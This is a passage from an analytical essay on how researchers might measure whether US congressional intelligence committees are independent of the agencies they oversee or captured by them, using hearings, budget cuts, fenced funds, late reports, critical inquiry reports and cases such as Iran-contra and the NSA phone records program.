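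Remarks in real hearings can be hard to classify. Johnson describes how Senator Barry Goldwater turned the questioning away from the CIA and toward Congress, which he said had "more leaks than the men's room at Anheuser-Busch". The remark is hostile to Congress rather than the agency, and it isn't a question, so coders also need a rule for speeches.

### Four types of overseer

Johnson (2008), in *The Church Committee Investigation of 1975 and the Evolution of Modern Intelligence*, sorted legislators since 1975 into four types. "Ostriches" ignore intelligence and leave it to the executive. "Cheerleaders" explain its value to the public and fund it generously. "Lemon-suckers" consistently find fault with American attempts to spy on adversaries or overthrow unfriendly regimes. "Guardians" act as the agencies' partners in Congress but also keep examining their budgets and operations, and insist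 on competence and respect for the law. Johnson thinks guardians fit democratic theory best, but most members were cheerleaders.

The four types fit a grid with two questions, whether a member supports the agencies and whether the member tests them.

| | Seldom tests the agencies | Often tests the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| **Seldom supports them** | Ostrich | Lemon-sucker |
| **Often supports them** | Cheerleader | Guardian |

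An outsider could place members on this grid from the public record. They would measure support by a member's speeches and votes in defense of the agencies, and testing by the share of the member's questions that meet Ann and Ben's rule. The result depends on the threshold for that share. A member who regularly defends the agencies and asks three hard questions out of twenty, or 15 percent, is a guardian if the threshold is 10 percent and a cheerleader if it is 25 percent. A study should fix the threshold in advance and report how many members would change type if it were different.

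Members also change over time. Johnson reports that Edward Boland, as chairman of the House committee, often tried to stifle aggressive oversight until two junior members, Les Aspin and Romano Mazzoli, pushed him to act. Goldwater disliked oversight until the CIA's director misled him about operations in Nicaragua. Goss went from critic to advocate when George W. Bush replaced Clinton, which suggests party mattered. Classifying each member for each two-year Congress is better than using a single label for a whole career, which would hide such changes.

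The label "cheerleader" describes what members do, not why they do it, so it is an obvious reason to suspect capture but not proof of it. A legislator who arrived convinced that the country needed a bigger CIA would cheer from the first day, before the agency had done anything to win her over. It would be more suspicious if a guardian became a cheerleader after years of dinners and briefings, with the same party in the White House throughout.

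Johnson describes ostriches as deferential, but it is also hard to tell a member who leaves intelligence to the president on principle from one who won't make the effort to oversee it.

Johnson cites Aberbach's research on congressional committees, which found that "most oversight takes place in a general advocacy context". Friendly questions are therefore weak evidence of capture. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of captured committees and 70 percent of independent ones are friendly to the agencies they oversee. A captured committee is then only about 1.3 times as likely to be friendly as an independent one. Knowing whether the intelligence committees are friendlier than others with similar work would be more informative, but Johnson coded only intelligence hearings.

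Intelligence overseers also have a special reason to be advocates. In a 1996 report that Zegart quotes, the House committee wrote that intelligence has "no natural advocates in the public at large" and can hope for basic support only from the executive and from its overseers in Congress.

### Anger as performance

Members may ask hostile questions mainly to impress an audience, which political scientists call grandstanding. To measure it across many hearings, researchers can have readers judge a sample of members' statements, train a computer program on those judgments, and use it to score the remaining statements. A high score would mean the member was sending a political message more than seeking information.

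Members who have little power over legislation probably grandstand more, because a speech may be the most they can get out of a hearing. Intelligence overseers handle few bills and seldom appear in public, so an open hearing may tempt them to perform. Some of the hardball questioning that Johnson found in scandal hearings, where television crews were present, may have been grandstanding.

Automated scores can cover thousands of hearings, far more than two people could read. But a program picks up any mistakes in the judgments it is trained on, and a grandstanding score doesn't measure how hard a question is. A probing question and a friendly request for information could both score low.

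Simpler programs count hostile words, so they would probably rate question 5 in the table as the hardest of the ten and miss question 4, which contains none. A large language model could apply Ann and Ben's written rule and might code question 4 as hard, but researchers would still have to check its codes against those of human readers.

A member's actions after asking an angry question are a better guide to whether the anger was serious. During the 2002 congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks, the CIA's director, George Tenet, spoke for fifty minutes at a public hearing when he had been given ten, although Senator Bob Graham, the co-chair, had asked him to be brief. Johnson reports that Tenet also withdrew witnesses at the last minute and refused to declassify information the inquiry wanted to publish. When Tenet later withheld documents on Iraq and failed to appear at a closed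 hearing, Graham accused the CIA of "obstructionism".

Graham's anger looks genuine, because he wanted particular documents and was insisting on an appearance at a hearing the public would never see. By Johnson's account, most of Graham's colleagues viewed the agencies more favorably. Some scolded the agencies for their mistakes before the attacks, but the inquiry's members as a whole seemed reluctant to press for major reforms. A study that coded only the tone of the questions would have rated the members who did the scolding too highly.

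### Questions asked in private

Public hearings may be a poor sample of how overseers behave. The committee decides which sessions to open, and officials often can't answer the hardest questions in public without revealing secrets. A responsible member may therefore save those questions for a closed session, making the committee look softer in public than it is. Public hearings could also make the committee look tougher than it is, since a member who wants publicity has less reason to be tough on officials when no one is watching.

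The surviving evidence about closed sessions from before the permanent committees existed suggests that members were gentle questioners. *Sharing Secrets With Lawmakers* (Snider, 1997) uses CIA records to count the agency's briefings to the committees that then oversaw it. For 1968, the records show one briefing to the House Armed Services Committee, three to House Appropriations, and two to each of the corresponding Senate committees. Often nobody kept a record of what happened, and members reportedly sometimes asked no questions.

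The permanent committees have more staff to prepare their members, and some members have evidently pressed officials hard. Eshoo complained in 2004 that it took twenty or thirty questions to get information, which suggests persistence but also that the agencies were not making it easy. Researchers could learn how misleading public hearings are by coding the transcripts of closed ones when the government declassifies them, but declassification may take decades.

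Some of the most important questioning may happen outside hearings. According to Johnson, Tenet preferred to discuss issues one-on-one with the committees' chairs and senior minority members. Some earlier directors had quietly told only the chair about an operation, then counted on the chair's support if it failed and other members asked why nobody had told them. In such a conversation, a director might face the toughest questions of the year or gain a defender, and without a transcript, a coder couldn't tell which.

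## Money withheld and deadlines enforced

An agency loses little by sending a witness to a hearing, even if the questions are sharp, but it loses more if overseers cancel one of its programs, withhold part of its budget or penalize it for a late report. A captured committee could hold hearings all year, but it would avoid using these penalties against the agency it serves.

Suppose 90 percent of independent committees and 85 percent of captured ones would hold a hearing on a troubled program, while 30 percent of independent committees and 5 percent of captured ones would vote to end it. A hearing would then be almost no evidence of independence. A vote to end the program would be much better evidence, because an independent committee is six times as likely as a captured one to vote that way. The lack of such a vote would be only weak evidence of capture, because 95 percent of captured committees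 and 70 percent of independent ones would let the program continue, a ratio of about 1.4.

A budget cut is better evidence that overseers have tested what an agency told them if it targets a specific failure. *The Agency and the Hill*, Snider's history, which the CIA published in 2008, describes how the CIA's director complained to senators in January 1964 that the fiscal year was half over and he still did not know his budget. Richard Russell, the senator who had wanted Congress to take the CIA partly on faith, thought the agency had "hypnotized" the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee. He suggested a cut "just to let you know that Congress is around", and the agency lost $25 million. Russell was evidently willing to hurt the agency, but he was not responding to any fault in a program.

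### From request to appropriation

Money for an intelligence program goes through three steps.

1. The president sends Congress a request, and the agencies supply detailed justifications. In early 1977 the new Senate committee's budget subcommittee examined eleven volumes of them from the CIA and held 40 hours of hearings, according to Snider.
2. The intelligence committees write authorization bills, which set a level for each program. The sums are in a classified annex, and the bill gives the annex the force of law. Negotiators from the two chambers then agree on a single version.
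3. The appropriators' defense subcommittees write the spending bill. In theory they can go below the authorized level but not above it.

The other chamber can undo a committee's cut by refusing to accept it in negotiations. For military intelligence, the Senate committee can only recommend cuts informally to the Armed Services Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency can also appeal to the appropriators. Lee Hamilton testified that agencies "frequently, continually bypassed" him in this way when he chaired the House committee, Zegart reports. Tim Roemer, another former member, said officials would go to "two or three people on the Appropriations Committee".

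The limit on appropriators is weaker in practice than in theory. If they decide to fund a program before the authorization bill is finished, the authorizers usually find it easiest to accept the program, because otherwise they have to hold up their own bill or leave the money unauthorized.

The Senate committee lost a dispute with the appropriators over its first budget. In 1977 it removed the money for two small covert action programs that President Carter had approved. The decision shocked CIA officials, Snider writes, and they complained to the committee's leaders and the White House. They then worked with the appropriators' staff, who restored both programs. The appropriators took the same amount from the Contingency Reserve, a fund the CIA often used for covert actions it had not planned for.

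### How much of a cut survives

A simple formula measures how well a committee's cut holds up. Let R be the sum the president requested for a program, A the sum the intelligence committee was willing to authorize, and P the sum Congress finally appropriated. The share of the committee's cut that survives is

(R − P) / (R − A)

Suppose the president requests $100 million, the committee allows $80 million and the appropriators provide $95 million. The committee wanted to cut $20 million but the agency lost $5 million, so 25 percent of the cut took effect.

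A must come from the committee's own bill, not from the final act. If the authorizers give way and the final act authorizes $95 million, a researcher who used that figure would calculate 5/5, or 100 percent, and record the authorizers' defeat as a complete victory.

The formula gives misleading results, or none at all, when the figures do not describe a cut that the appropriators accepted or partly restored.

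| R | A | P | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 95 | 25% | Appropriators restored three quarters of the cut |
| 100 | 80 | 110 | −50% | Appropriators restored the cut and added money |
| 100 | 90 | 70 | 300% | Appropriators cut more deeply, perhaps for reasons of their own |
| 100 | 110 | 105 | 50% | The committee wanted an increase and got half of it |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | None | The committee proposed no cut, so the formula divides by zero |

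The formula also has to be applied program by program. In 1977 the appropriators restored all the funding for the two covert programs the committee had tried to stop, but they took the money from the reserve, so the committee's cut to the CIA's total budget survived in full.

Even with good figures, the formula measures a committee's power over money more than its independence. An agency that expects to lose 20 percent can ask for 25 percent more than it needs. Committee members can also look tough by proposing a harsh cut that they know the appropriators will reverse.

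### The satellite program

Outsiders rarely learn when appropriators reverse a cut, but they did in December 2004. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, told the Senate he would oppose the annual intelligence authorization because it paid for a secret program he called "totally unjustified and very wasteful and dangerous to national security". The Federation of American Scientists reproduced his speech from the *Congressional Record* (FAS 2004). He did not say what the program was. According to a *New York Times* report cited by Zegart, it was a satellite system whose cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather.

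Ron Wyden, another Democrat on the committee, said it had raised concerns about the program for four years and had tried to cancel it by unanimous vote in each of the last two. He said that independent reviews had found the program filled no major gap in intelligence, and that other programs could do the same work for far less money. The committee had also worried about how the government chose the main contractor.

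The program survived because the administration had requested it, the House wanted to keep it and the appropriators had already funded it. The final bill then authorized it in full. If the appropriators met the whole request, none of the Senate committee's cut took effect.

The unanimous votes are good evidence that the Senate committee was independent of the agency that wanted the satellite. The votes were specific and repeated, and Republicans opposed a program that a Republican administration wanted. The CIA later gave the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, a medal. But the National Reconnaissance Office runs most American spy satellites, so a committee could be strict about satellites and still be lenient with the CIA.

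Only four senators, all Democrats, refused to sign the final bill. The Republicans who had voted to cancel the satellite may have cared less about it, or may have thought the rest of the bill was worth accepting the satellite. The objectors were not trying to shrink the intelligence budget. Rockefeller's spokesperson said the senator wanted to spend the money on other, more important intelligence programs.

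The committee had more success over a longer period. In 2009 a congressional intelligence staff member told Zegart that the Senate had raised bipartisan objections to three satellite programs in the previous five years. "Two of the three have been killed," the staff member said, "but we are still fighting over the third." Asked how long the programs had been funded despite the objections, the staff member said "longer than they should have been".

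A study of a single year might record a complete failure for a committee that gets a program canceled two years later. A better measure would be the number of years between the committee's first vote against a program and the program's end, along with the money spent in between. Researchers would still have to establish what ended the program, since an administration may stop supporting a late, over-budget satellite even without pressure from Congress.

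### Unwilling committees and overruled ones

An agency can get all the money it asked for either because its oversight committee never proposes cuts or because appropriators reverse the cuts the committee proposes. Only the first case suggests capture, since in the second the committee tried to cut the budget but lacked the power.

A committee that is unwilling to withhold money may be captured, or the agency may have a good case. In 1965 some members of the House subcommittee that handled the CIA's budget complained that Congress knew too little about the agency's programs. They studied the request in detail and their staff demanded more documents, but the subcommittee still approved a budget almost 4 percent higher than the year before. Snider concludes that the agency had made a convincing case, though he relied heavily on CIA records, so this is partly the agency's own view. Still, approval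 after a close examination is weaker evidence of capture than approval without one.

A committee can also fight for an agency's money. When the two intelligence committees wrote the fiscal year 1979 authorization, they intervened to stop the House appropriators from making serious cuts to reconnaissance programs. A good partner might do that, but if a committee fought the appropriators year after year, and only to protect an agency's budget, capture would become more plausible.

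The main doubt about an overruled committee is whether it meant what it proposed, and a useful test is what its members do after they lose. Rockefeller opposed his own committee's bill and threatened to ask for a closed session for the whole Senate to debate the satellite. Members who had proposed the cut for show would have had little reason to keep fighting.

The appropriators may have overruled the committee because they had too little time to examine the program. Senator Kit Bond, who became the intelligence committee's vice chairman, said the defense subcommittee usually marked up the whole intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes", less time than his committee spent debating a single issue. Bond was not neutral, since he thought the authorizers had too little say over money, and a short markup can follow weeks of staff work. But Zegart's figures support his point about workload. For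 fiscal year 2010 the Senate subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion, or about $91 billion per staff member, compared with a median of about $25 billion for the Senate's appropriations subcommittees.

The subcommittee still covers intelligence along with the rest of defense. It held six hearings on the fiscal 2026 budget, with witnesses from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*.

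Busy appropriators may grant an agency's request because that is easiest, which would be neglect rather than capture. But an agency that needs to persuade only two or three people has an opportunity to capture them, and a study of only the intelligence committees would miss this.

### What the published totals show

For decades the government kept even the total intelligence budget secret. A 2007 law required it to publish the amount Congress appropriates for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the intelligence that policymakers use. The government has also published the president's request since 2011. The table gives recent figures in billions of dollars. They come from *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a web page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), except for the 2026 appropriation, which comes from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026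 Intelligence Appropriations*.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 62.3 | 65.7 | +3.4 |
| 2023 | 67.1 | 71.7 | +4.6 |
| 2024 | 72.4 | 76.5 | +4.1 |
| 2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | −0.1 |
| 2026 | 81.9 | 78.1 | −3.8 |

The separate Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, received $30.9 billion of the $33.6 billion requested for 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. Congress provided about $109 billion for the two programs combined, 5.6 percent less than the $115.5 billion requested.

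The totals can't establish that overseers indulged the agencies until 2024 and then became stricter. They give R and P for the whole program but not A, because the committees' own figures are secret. The public text of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51*, on the fiscal 2026 authorization bill, gives the president's request but leaves the committee's sums to a classified annex. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the $3.8 billion reduction came from the intelligence committees, the appropriators or a wider dispute over federal spending.

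Some budget reductions have nothing to do with intelligence. For fiscal year 2013, Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the National Intelligence Program, slightly more than the $52.6 billion requested. Automatic federal spending cuts, known as sequestration, then reduced it to $49.0 billion. Increases can also mislead. The 2024 appropriation included supplemental funding, which may have met a need that arose after the original request.

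The size of a cut also depends on whether it is measured against the request or the previous year's budget. The 2026 appropriation for the national program was $3.8 billion below the request but $4.8 billion above the previous year's figure. The Pentagon has asked for $50 billion for military intelligence in 2027, 62 percent more than it received for 2026. If Congress gave it $40 billion, overseers could say they had cut the request by a fifth, but the program would still have grown by 29 percent.

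Above all, totals don't show what happens to individual programs. If a committee cancels a satellite that costs $1 billion a year and gives the money to analysts, the agency that builds the satellite loses badly, but the total stays the same. Rockefeller wanted this kind of transfer in 2004, so even if he had won, the published total might not have changed.

### Fenced funds

A legislature can also put pressure on an agency without cutting a program. It can fence funds, which means forbidding the agency to spend certain money until it meets a condition. For example, Congress might approve $200 million for a new surveillance system but hold back $20 million until the agency delivers the results of an independent test. This gives the agency a strong reason to deliver the results quickly.

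According to the Congressional Research Service, the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 forbids spending appropriated funds on a covert action unless the president issues a formal finding to Congress that explains the operation's importance. This is much stronger than a duty to inform legislators after the money has been spent. In 1965, the CIA had agreed only to tell its subcommittees within 48 hours of getting approval to draw on the Contingency Reserve. Russell later thought the committees should have a chance to object before the CIA took the money, but he did not insist.

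Conditions on funding control only the money they cover. In the 1980s Congress passed the Boland Amendments to curb covert action in Nicaragua. Johnson reports that White House staff got around them with the Iran-contra operation, which they ran through a secret, privately financed organization. The restrictions did constrain the staff, who would otherwise have had no need to evade them, but a researcher who checked only whether officials had spent appropriated money properly could have missed the evasion.

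A researcher who uses fenced funds as an indicator would need to know how much money the committee withheld, what it demanded, and whether the agency complied before it got the money. A small sum may not matter to the agency, and a captured committee could set a condition that the agency already planned to meet. If the committee regularly waives its conditions at the deadline, its fences put little pressure on the agency. Outsiders cannot see fences written into a classified annex. The appropriators or the other chamber can also remove a fence, much as they can reverse a cut.

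### Late reports

The agencies owed the House Intelligence Committee 87 reports on May 1, 2002, and 92 percent of them, about 80, were late, according to a press account that Johnson cites.

The figure measures the agencies' conduct more directly than the committee's. The agencies may have thought they could safely ignore the deadline, or they may have been overloaded, since it fell less than eight months after the September 11 attacks. Johnson himself thought 87 reports were too many. A count also gives a late report on an unlawful operation the same weight as a late report on office space.

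The committee's response would be better evidence of whether it was independent. It could have held back money, delayed a program or called in the responsible officials to explain. Johnson mentions no penalty for the late reports. A year after the deadline, he recommended fewer reports and "stiff penalties" for officials who missed reasonable deadlines, which suggests that the existing penalties were weak or unused.

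A committee's failure to punish late reports fits capture, neglect and deference about equally well. A captured committee would excuse the agency, a neglectful one might not notice that the reports were missing, and a deferential one would assume that the agency had more important things to do. The failure may also reflect weakness, because a committee can't convincingly threaten cuts that the appropriators regularly reverse. Zegart argues that this makes agencies less inclined to respond to the intelligence committees.

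The 2002 figure is too old to describe the committees today, and there seems to be no regular public count to replace it. The committees could publish one each year without revealing secrets, giving the number of reports due, the number late, the typical delay and the penalties imposed. A committee that withheld money over the ten most important of 80 late reports would look much more independent than one that received 60 of the 87 on time and did nothing about the rest.

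## Critical reports, and who found the problem first

The intelligence committees sometimes write reports about the agencies they oversee. A long, critical report is among the most revealing things a committee publishes. Members put their names to specific accusations after their staff have read documents that outsiders can't see, and the agency has to respond. Simply counting reports would miss this evidence, because a whitewash would count as much as a critical report.

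### Five questions to ask of a report

- Did the committee find fault, and how specifically? Members who complain of "poor coordination" risk less than members who quote an agency's claim and then the cable that disproves it.
- How much of the report did the public get to read?
- How long did release take, counting from the committee's vote to approve the report?
- Did members of both parties vote for it?
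- How many of its recommendations had the government carried out after a fixed period, such as two years?

The five answers are better kept separate than added into one score. A committee might publish a report quickly, in full and with every member's support because the agency didn't much mind its contents. The table applies the questions to the best-known inquiries since 2001.

| | September 11 joint inquiry | Iraq intelligence | CIA interrogation |
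|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to approve | Unanimous in both committees, December 2002 | Unanimous, June 17, 2004 | 9 to 6, December 13, 2012 |
| Main release | July 24, 2003 | July 9, 2004 | December 9, 2014 |
| Wait | About 7 months; over 13 years for one part | 22 days | Almost 2 years |
| What the public got | 858 pages, with one part missing | Over 500 pages, with deletions | A summary of about 500 pages from a study of over 6,700 |
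| Main fault found | Agencies missed the meaning of what they knew | Key judgments went beyond the evidence | The CIA misled others about brutal and ineffective methods |
| Recommendations | 19, with little early action | None to count | None in the report itself |

### The joint inquiry into September 11

The two intelligence committees investigated the attacks together, which standing committees of the House and Senate had never done before. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Activities* (2003), their staff reviewed about 500,000 pages of documents and conducted almost 300 interviews, and the committees held 22 joint hearings, 13 of them closed. They concluded that the agencies had substantial information relevant to the attacks but failed to see what it meant as a whole.

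Aftergood (2003), in *Joint Inquiry Report on 9/11*, called the declassification process "arduous". He pointed to an appendix of about 25 pages describing what investigators had not been allowed to see, including the President's Daily Brief and information on intelligence budget requests. The appendix is good evidence of independence, since a captured committee would have little reason to publish how agencies had obstructed it.

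The government withheld the "28 pages", the part of the report on possible Saudi support for the hijackers, until July 2016. There is a more innocent explanation for the delay than a cover-up. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Publishes Declassified 28 Pages* (2016), the Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, described the contents as unverified leads that the agencies later investigated. The leaders of the 9/11 Commission said their staff had spent 18 months following up these leads and others, according to Fortune's *Secret Chapter of 9/11 Inquiry Released After 13 Year Wait* (2016). The executive was also mainly responsible for the delay. Adam Schiff, the House committee's senior Democrat, had urged release for several years, but the Senate committee never used its own power to vote for publication.

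The inquiry's members were meek in one respect. Johnson reports that after accusations of leaks, they let the FBI investigate their committees, although the FBI was one of the agencies they were investigating.

The five questions also don't show whether a committee examined its own conduct. Between 1995 and 2002 the CIA circulated twelve reports warning that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, and by Johnson's account the intelligence committees received them too. Senator Bob Graham, who co-chaired the inquiry, said in October 2002 that overseers "should have been more demanding" of the agencies. Committees that investigate a failure they share have a reason to put most of the blame on the agencies, so their criticism of the agencies is weaker evidence of independence than it looks.

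One of the inquiry's nineteen recommendations was to create a powerful director of national intelligence. Senator Richard Shelby warned in his additional views, *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform*, that the road to reform was "littered with the carcasses of forgotten studies and ignored reports". Washington at first ignored the inquiry's report too, as a former White House adviser complained. In December 2004 Congress created the position, but with less power than reformers wanted. A researcher would therefore have scored that recommendation as a failure after one year but a partial success after two.

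### Iraq's weapons

In an October 2002 estimate, the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of these weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent more than a year examining the estimate. It approved its report by a unanimous vote (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004). *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found that the judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the intelligence behind them.

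A committee captured by the CIA probably would not have published this report. Pat Roberts chaired the committee, so the medal the CIA gave him in 2007 is harder to read as a reward for protecting the agency.

The committee reached unanimity partly by leaving out how the Bush administration had used the intelligence, a question that divided its members. Senator Olympia Snowe's office (2004) expected a second report on that subject later that year. In November 2005 Democrats forced the Senate into closed session to protest the delay. The committee finished the work only in June 2008, after Democrats had taken control, and most Republican members voted against the report on the administration's public statements. The first report is good evidence that the committee was independent of the agencies, but the delay in the second suggests deference to the president, party loyalty or both.

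### Interrogation

In March 2009 the Senate committee voted 14 to 1 to study the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Republicans withdrew from the study later that year, after the attorney general opened a criminal inquiry that made CIA officers unlikely to give interviews. The staff relied instead on more than six million pages of records. Snowe was the only Republican to vote for the finished study in December 2012.

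The committee concluded that the CIA's harsh methods had not been an effective way to obtain intelligence, and that the agency had given inaccurate information about them to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed much of this. In a long dissent, the Republicans criticized the lack of interviews.

In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to seek release of the summary, with support from some members who had rejected its conclusions. The committee and the executive branch then argued for months about how much of it to black out.

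During the inquiry CIA employees had also searched computers that the committee's staff were using. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the Democratic chairwoman, denounced the search on the Senate floor in 2014. A CIA review board later cleared the officers involved, according to a January 2015 *New York Times* report cited in *Congress and the American Experiment in Holding Intelligence Agencies Accountable* (Johnson, 2016). Overseers in 2002 had accepted an investigation by an agency they were examining, but Feinstein fought back despite some political damage to herself, since her own party held the White House.

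This inquiry had the narrowest support of the three and, apart from the 28 pages, the longest wait for release. Yet it is arguably the best evidence of independence, because the committee accused the CIA of deceiving its overseers and kept pressing for publication while the agency resisted. A committee can criticize an agency's performance and still conclude that it needs more money or authority, but a charge of deception is much harder to use in the agency's favor.

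Partisanship is another possible explanation, because Democrats were investigating a program that had begun under a Republican president. After Republicans took control of the Senate in 2015, the new chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full study. His request shows that a new chairman can quickly change how a committee treats its own findings. It need not mean that the CIA had captured him, because he had long thought the study was flawed.

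### How many recommendations are carried out

*Spying Blind* (Zegart 2007) contains the most thorough count of what happens to proposals for intelligence reform. It covers twelve unclassified studies that government bodies, commissions and think tanks produced in the decade before September 11. The studies contained 514 recommendations, 340 of them about intelligence.

| Outcome before September 11, 2001 | Number | Share |
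|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Zegart checked documents and asked people who had worked on the studies or in the agencies, using at least two sources for each recommendation. When the sources disagreed, she took the more generous answer. She also dropped 25 recommendations whose outcome nobody could establish. The true record may therefore have been even worse than her figures.

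Some of the 35 successes were minor. Zegart notes in the book that they included several calls for more study. In *9/11*, a blog post about her findings, Zegart (2007) wrote that such calls made up most of the 35. If so, at most 17 of the 340 recommendations, or 5 percent, led to a substantive reform that the government fully carried out.

These figures are strong evidence that the agencies resisted change, but we can learn little from them about whether overseers were captured. Only one of the twelve studies came from a congressional intelligence committee, a 1996 study by the House committee's staff. It contributed 74 of the 340 recommendations, more than any other study. Even if all 35 successes had come from that study, the government would have fully carried out fewer than half of its recommendations.

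Overseers often lack the power to turn their recommendations into law. In November 2001 Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, proposed moving three large intelligence agencies out of the Pentagon's control. The plan failed after the secretary of defense objected. In 2002 a congressional intelligence staff member complained to Zegart, "We're a subcommittee of armed services. They swallow our bills."

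A high adoption rate can also mislead, because an agency will gladly carry out recommendations that give it more power. Six weeks after September 11, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which gave the FBI powers that had failed to win approval in earlier years. Zegart thought it more important to change how FBI agents did their jobs, which Congress did not require. An adoption rate would be better evidence of independence if it covered only recommendations the agency opposed.

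### Johnson's shock theory

Researchers can look at what prompted an investigation as well as what the overseers' report says. Johnson argues that legislators put little effort into overseeing intelligence until a scandal or failure forces them to. The press and voters then demand answers, members investigate intensely, and Congress may tighten the rules. Attention fades until the next shock, much as members asked hard questions during scandals and soft ones in routine hearings.

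He counted three years of intense inquiry in the 28 he studied, or roughly 11 percent. None of the four alarms that led to those inquiries came from the committees, and two came from newspapers.

Johnson's list leaves out the problems that overseers found and fixed in secret, so the record may be less damning than it looks. If the Senate committee had quietly won its long fight against the wasteful satellite program, outsiders would never have known about it. A fair measure would include the problems that the committees discovered through routine oversight, but that number is classified, if anyone has kept a count.

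In 2013 Johnson compared press coverage with the vigor of oversight in ten major shocks since 1947. Overseers often did little when coverage was light, more when it was moderate and most when it was heavy.

The pattern fits the theory, but ten cases cannot establish what caused it. Johnson chose the shocks himself and acknowledged that others might choose differently. He included the suspicion that the CIA had helped cover up the Watergate burglary, which turned out not to be much of a scandal, but left out the CIA's harsh interrogations. Coverage may have pushed legislators to act, but a more serious scandal would probably attract both more reporters and more legislators, and televised hearings generate coverage themselves. A researcher could partly separate these effects by counting only the stories that appeared before a committee first acted.

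Press attention also seems more likely to start inquiries than to produce reforms. Few events have had more coverage than September 11, yet by Zegart's account the president and Congress passed up four chances to reform intelligence in the next fifteen months. They acted in 2004, when the 9/11 Commission and victims' families were campaigning for change. Between July and December of that year, those groups received more national television news coverage than the Iraq war.

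### Who knew what, and when

Some overseers may have known about a program for years before the press makes it public. In each episode, the order in which people found out is therefore more informative than only who raised the alarm.

| Episode | Who made it public | What overseers already knew | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic spying, 1974 | *New York Times* | CIA director had briefed a few subcommittee leaders on possible abuses in 1973 | Both chambers opened major inquiries |
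| Iran-contra, 1986 | A Middle Eastern publication | Heard rumors, asked, and received false denials | Joint hearings and tighter oversight laws |
| Warrantless wiretapping, 2005 | *New York Times* | A few leaders had received briefings since 2001 | Senate committee rejected a full investigation; Congress later legalized much of the program |
| CIA interrogation, from 2002 | Press reports, including the *Washington Post* on secret prisons in 2005 | Four committee leaders had received briefings; most members had not | A long Senate study, beginning in 2009 |
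| Bulk phone records | *USA Today* in 2006; the *Guardian*, with a leaked court order, in 2013 | Committees had received briefings | Senate committee backed keeping the program with limits; Congress ended it in 2015 |

The press was first in all five cases, but the committees often discovered much more. In 1975 the Senate's investigators went far beyond the first newspaper stories about the CIA and exposed, among other things, a large FBI campaign against political groups. The study of interrogation also established much that reporters had not known. An outsider who recorded only who first revealed each program would give the committees no credit for discovering its extent.

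The phone records program also shows that a press report doesn't always prompt action. The program continued after *USA Today* described it in 2006. Pressure for reform became much stronger seven years later, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked a secret court order that proved the program existed.

### When overseers did not know

Iran-contra is the clearest case of officials withholding information from overseers. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House committee at the time, later told Johnson of the officials he had questioned, "They lied to me." One CIA officer defended his misleading answers to the congressional investigation as "technically correct". After the scandal, Congress created an independent inspector general for the CIA in 1989, and Snider describes changes to oversight that continued until 1991.

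Hamilton was too trusting, but the lies are evidence against capture. Officials have less need to deceive a committee they expect to take their side. They may still hide a program from friendly overseers for fear of leaks, so the lies don't rule out capture. Overseers may also have been neglectful if they could have found out by asking a few questions.

### When overseers objected in secret

In July 2003, after a briefing on the wiretapping program, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He said security rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers, and that he could not fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy and released it after the *New York Times* exposed the program in December 2005. Until then, he would have looked to an outsider like a senior overseer who knew about the wiretapping and raised no objection.

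Roberts replied that Rockefeller had often voiced support for the program in private. Without a full record of the briefings, the public couldn't settle the dispute. A letter in a safe shows that a member had doubts, but it takes little effort to write and can later protect the writer from blame. Rockefeller had gone much further in 2004, when he publicly opposed the secret satellite program. But the whole committee knew about the satellite and had voted against it, while he could discuss the wiretapping with only a handful of people.

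Such rules can make an independent overseer look captured. Members who object can't explain their objections to voters, and may not be able to ask their colleagues for votes. If they support the annual intelligence bill for other reasons, they also appear to support the secret program it funds.

Suppose that while a program is secret, 95 percent of captured overseers and 90 percent of independent ones say nothing about it in public. Silence is then only about 1.06 times as likely from a captured overseer as from an independent one, so it is almost useless for telling the two apart.

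Some members have hinted in public at what they could not disclose. In 2011 the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was secretly interpreting the PATRIOT Act. They could not say they meant phone records. In March 2013 Wyden asked the director of national intelligence in an open hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, at least not wittingly. The question seemed routine to outsiders until Snowden's leak three months later showed that it was one of the hardest an overseer had asked in public.

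A committee could make such objections easier to verify without exposing secrets. Members could file dated dissents with its clerk, who would publish the number filed each year and release the texts once the programs became public.

### When overseers knew and defended the program

Members who know about a program and still defend it despite good evidence that it is unlawful or ineffective are behaving as captured overseers would. Suppose 80 percent of captured overseers and 30 percent of independent ones would defend such a program after it was exposed. A captured overseer would then be about 2.7 times as likely as an independent one to defend it publicly, so a public defense is useful evidence of capture but far from proof.

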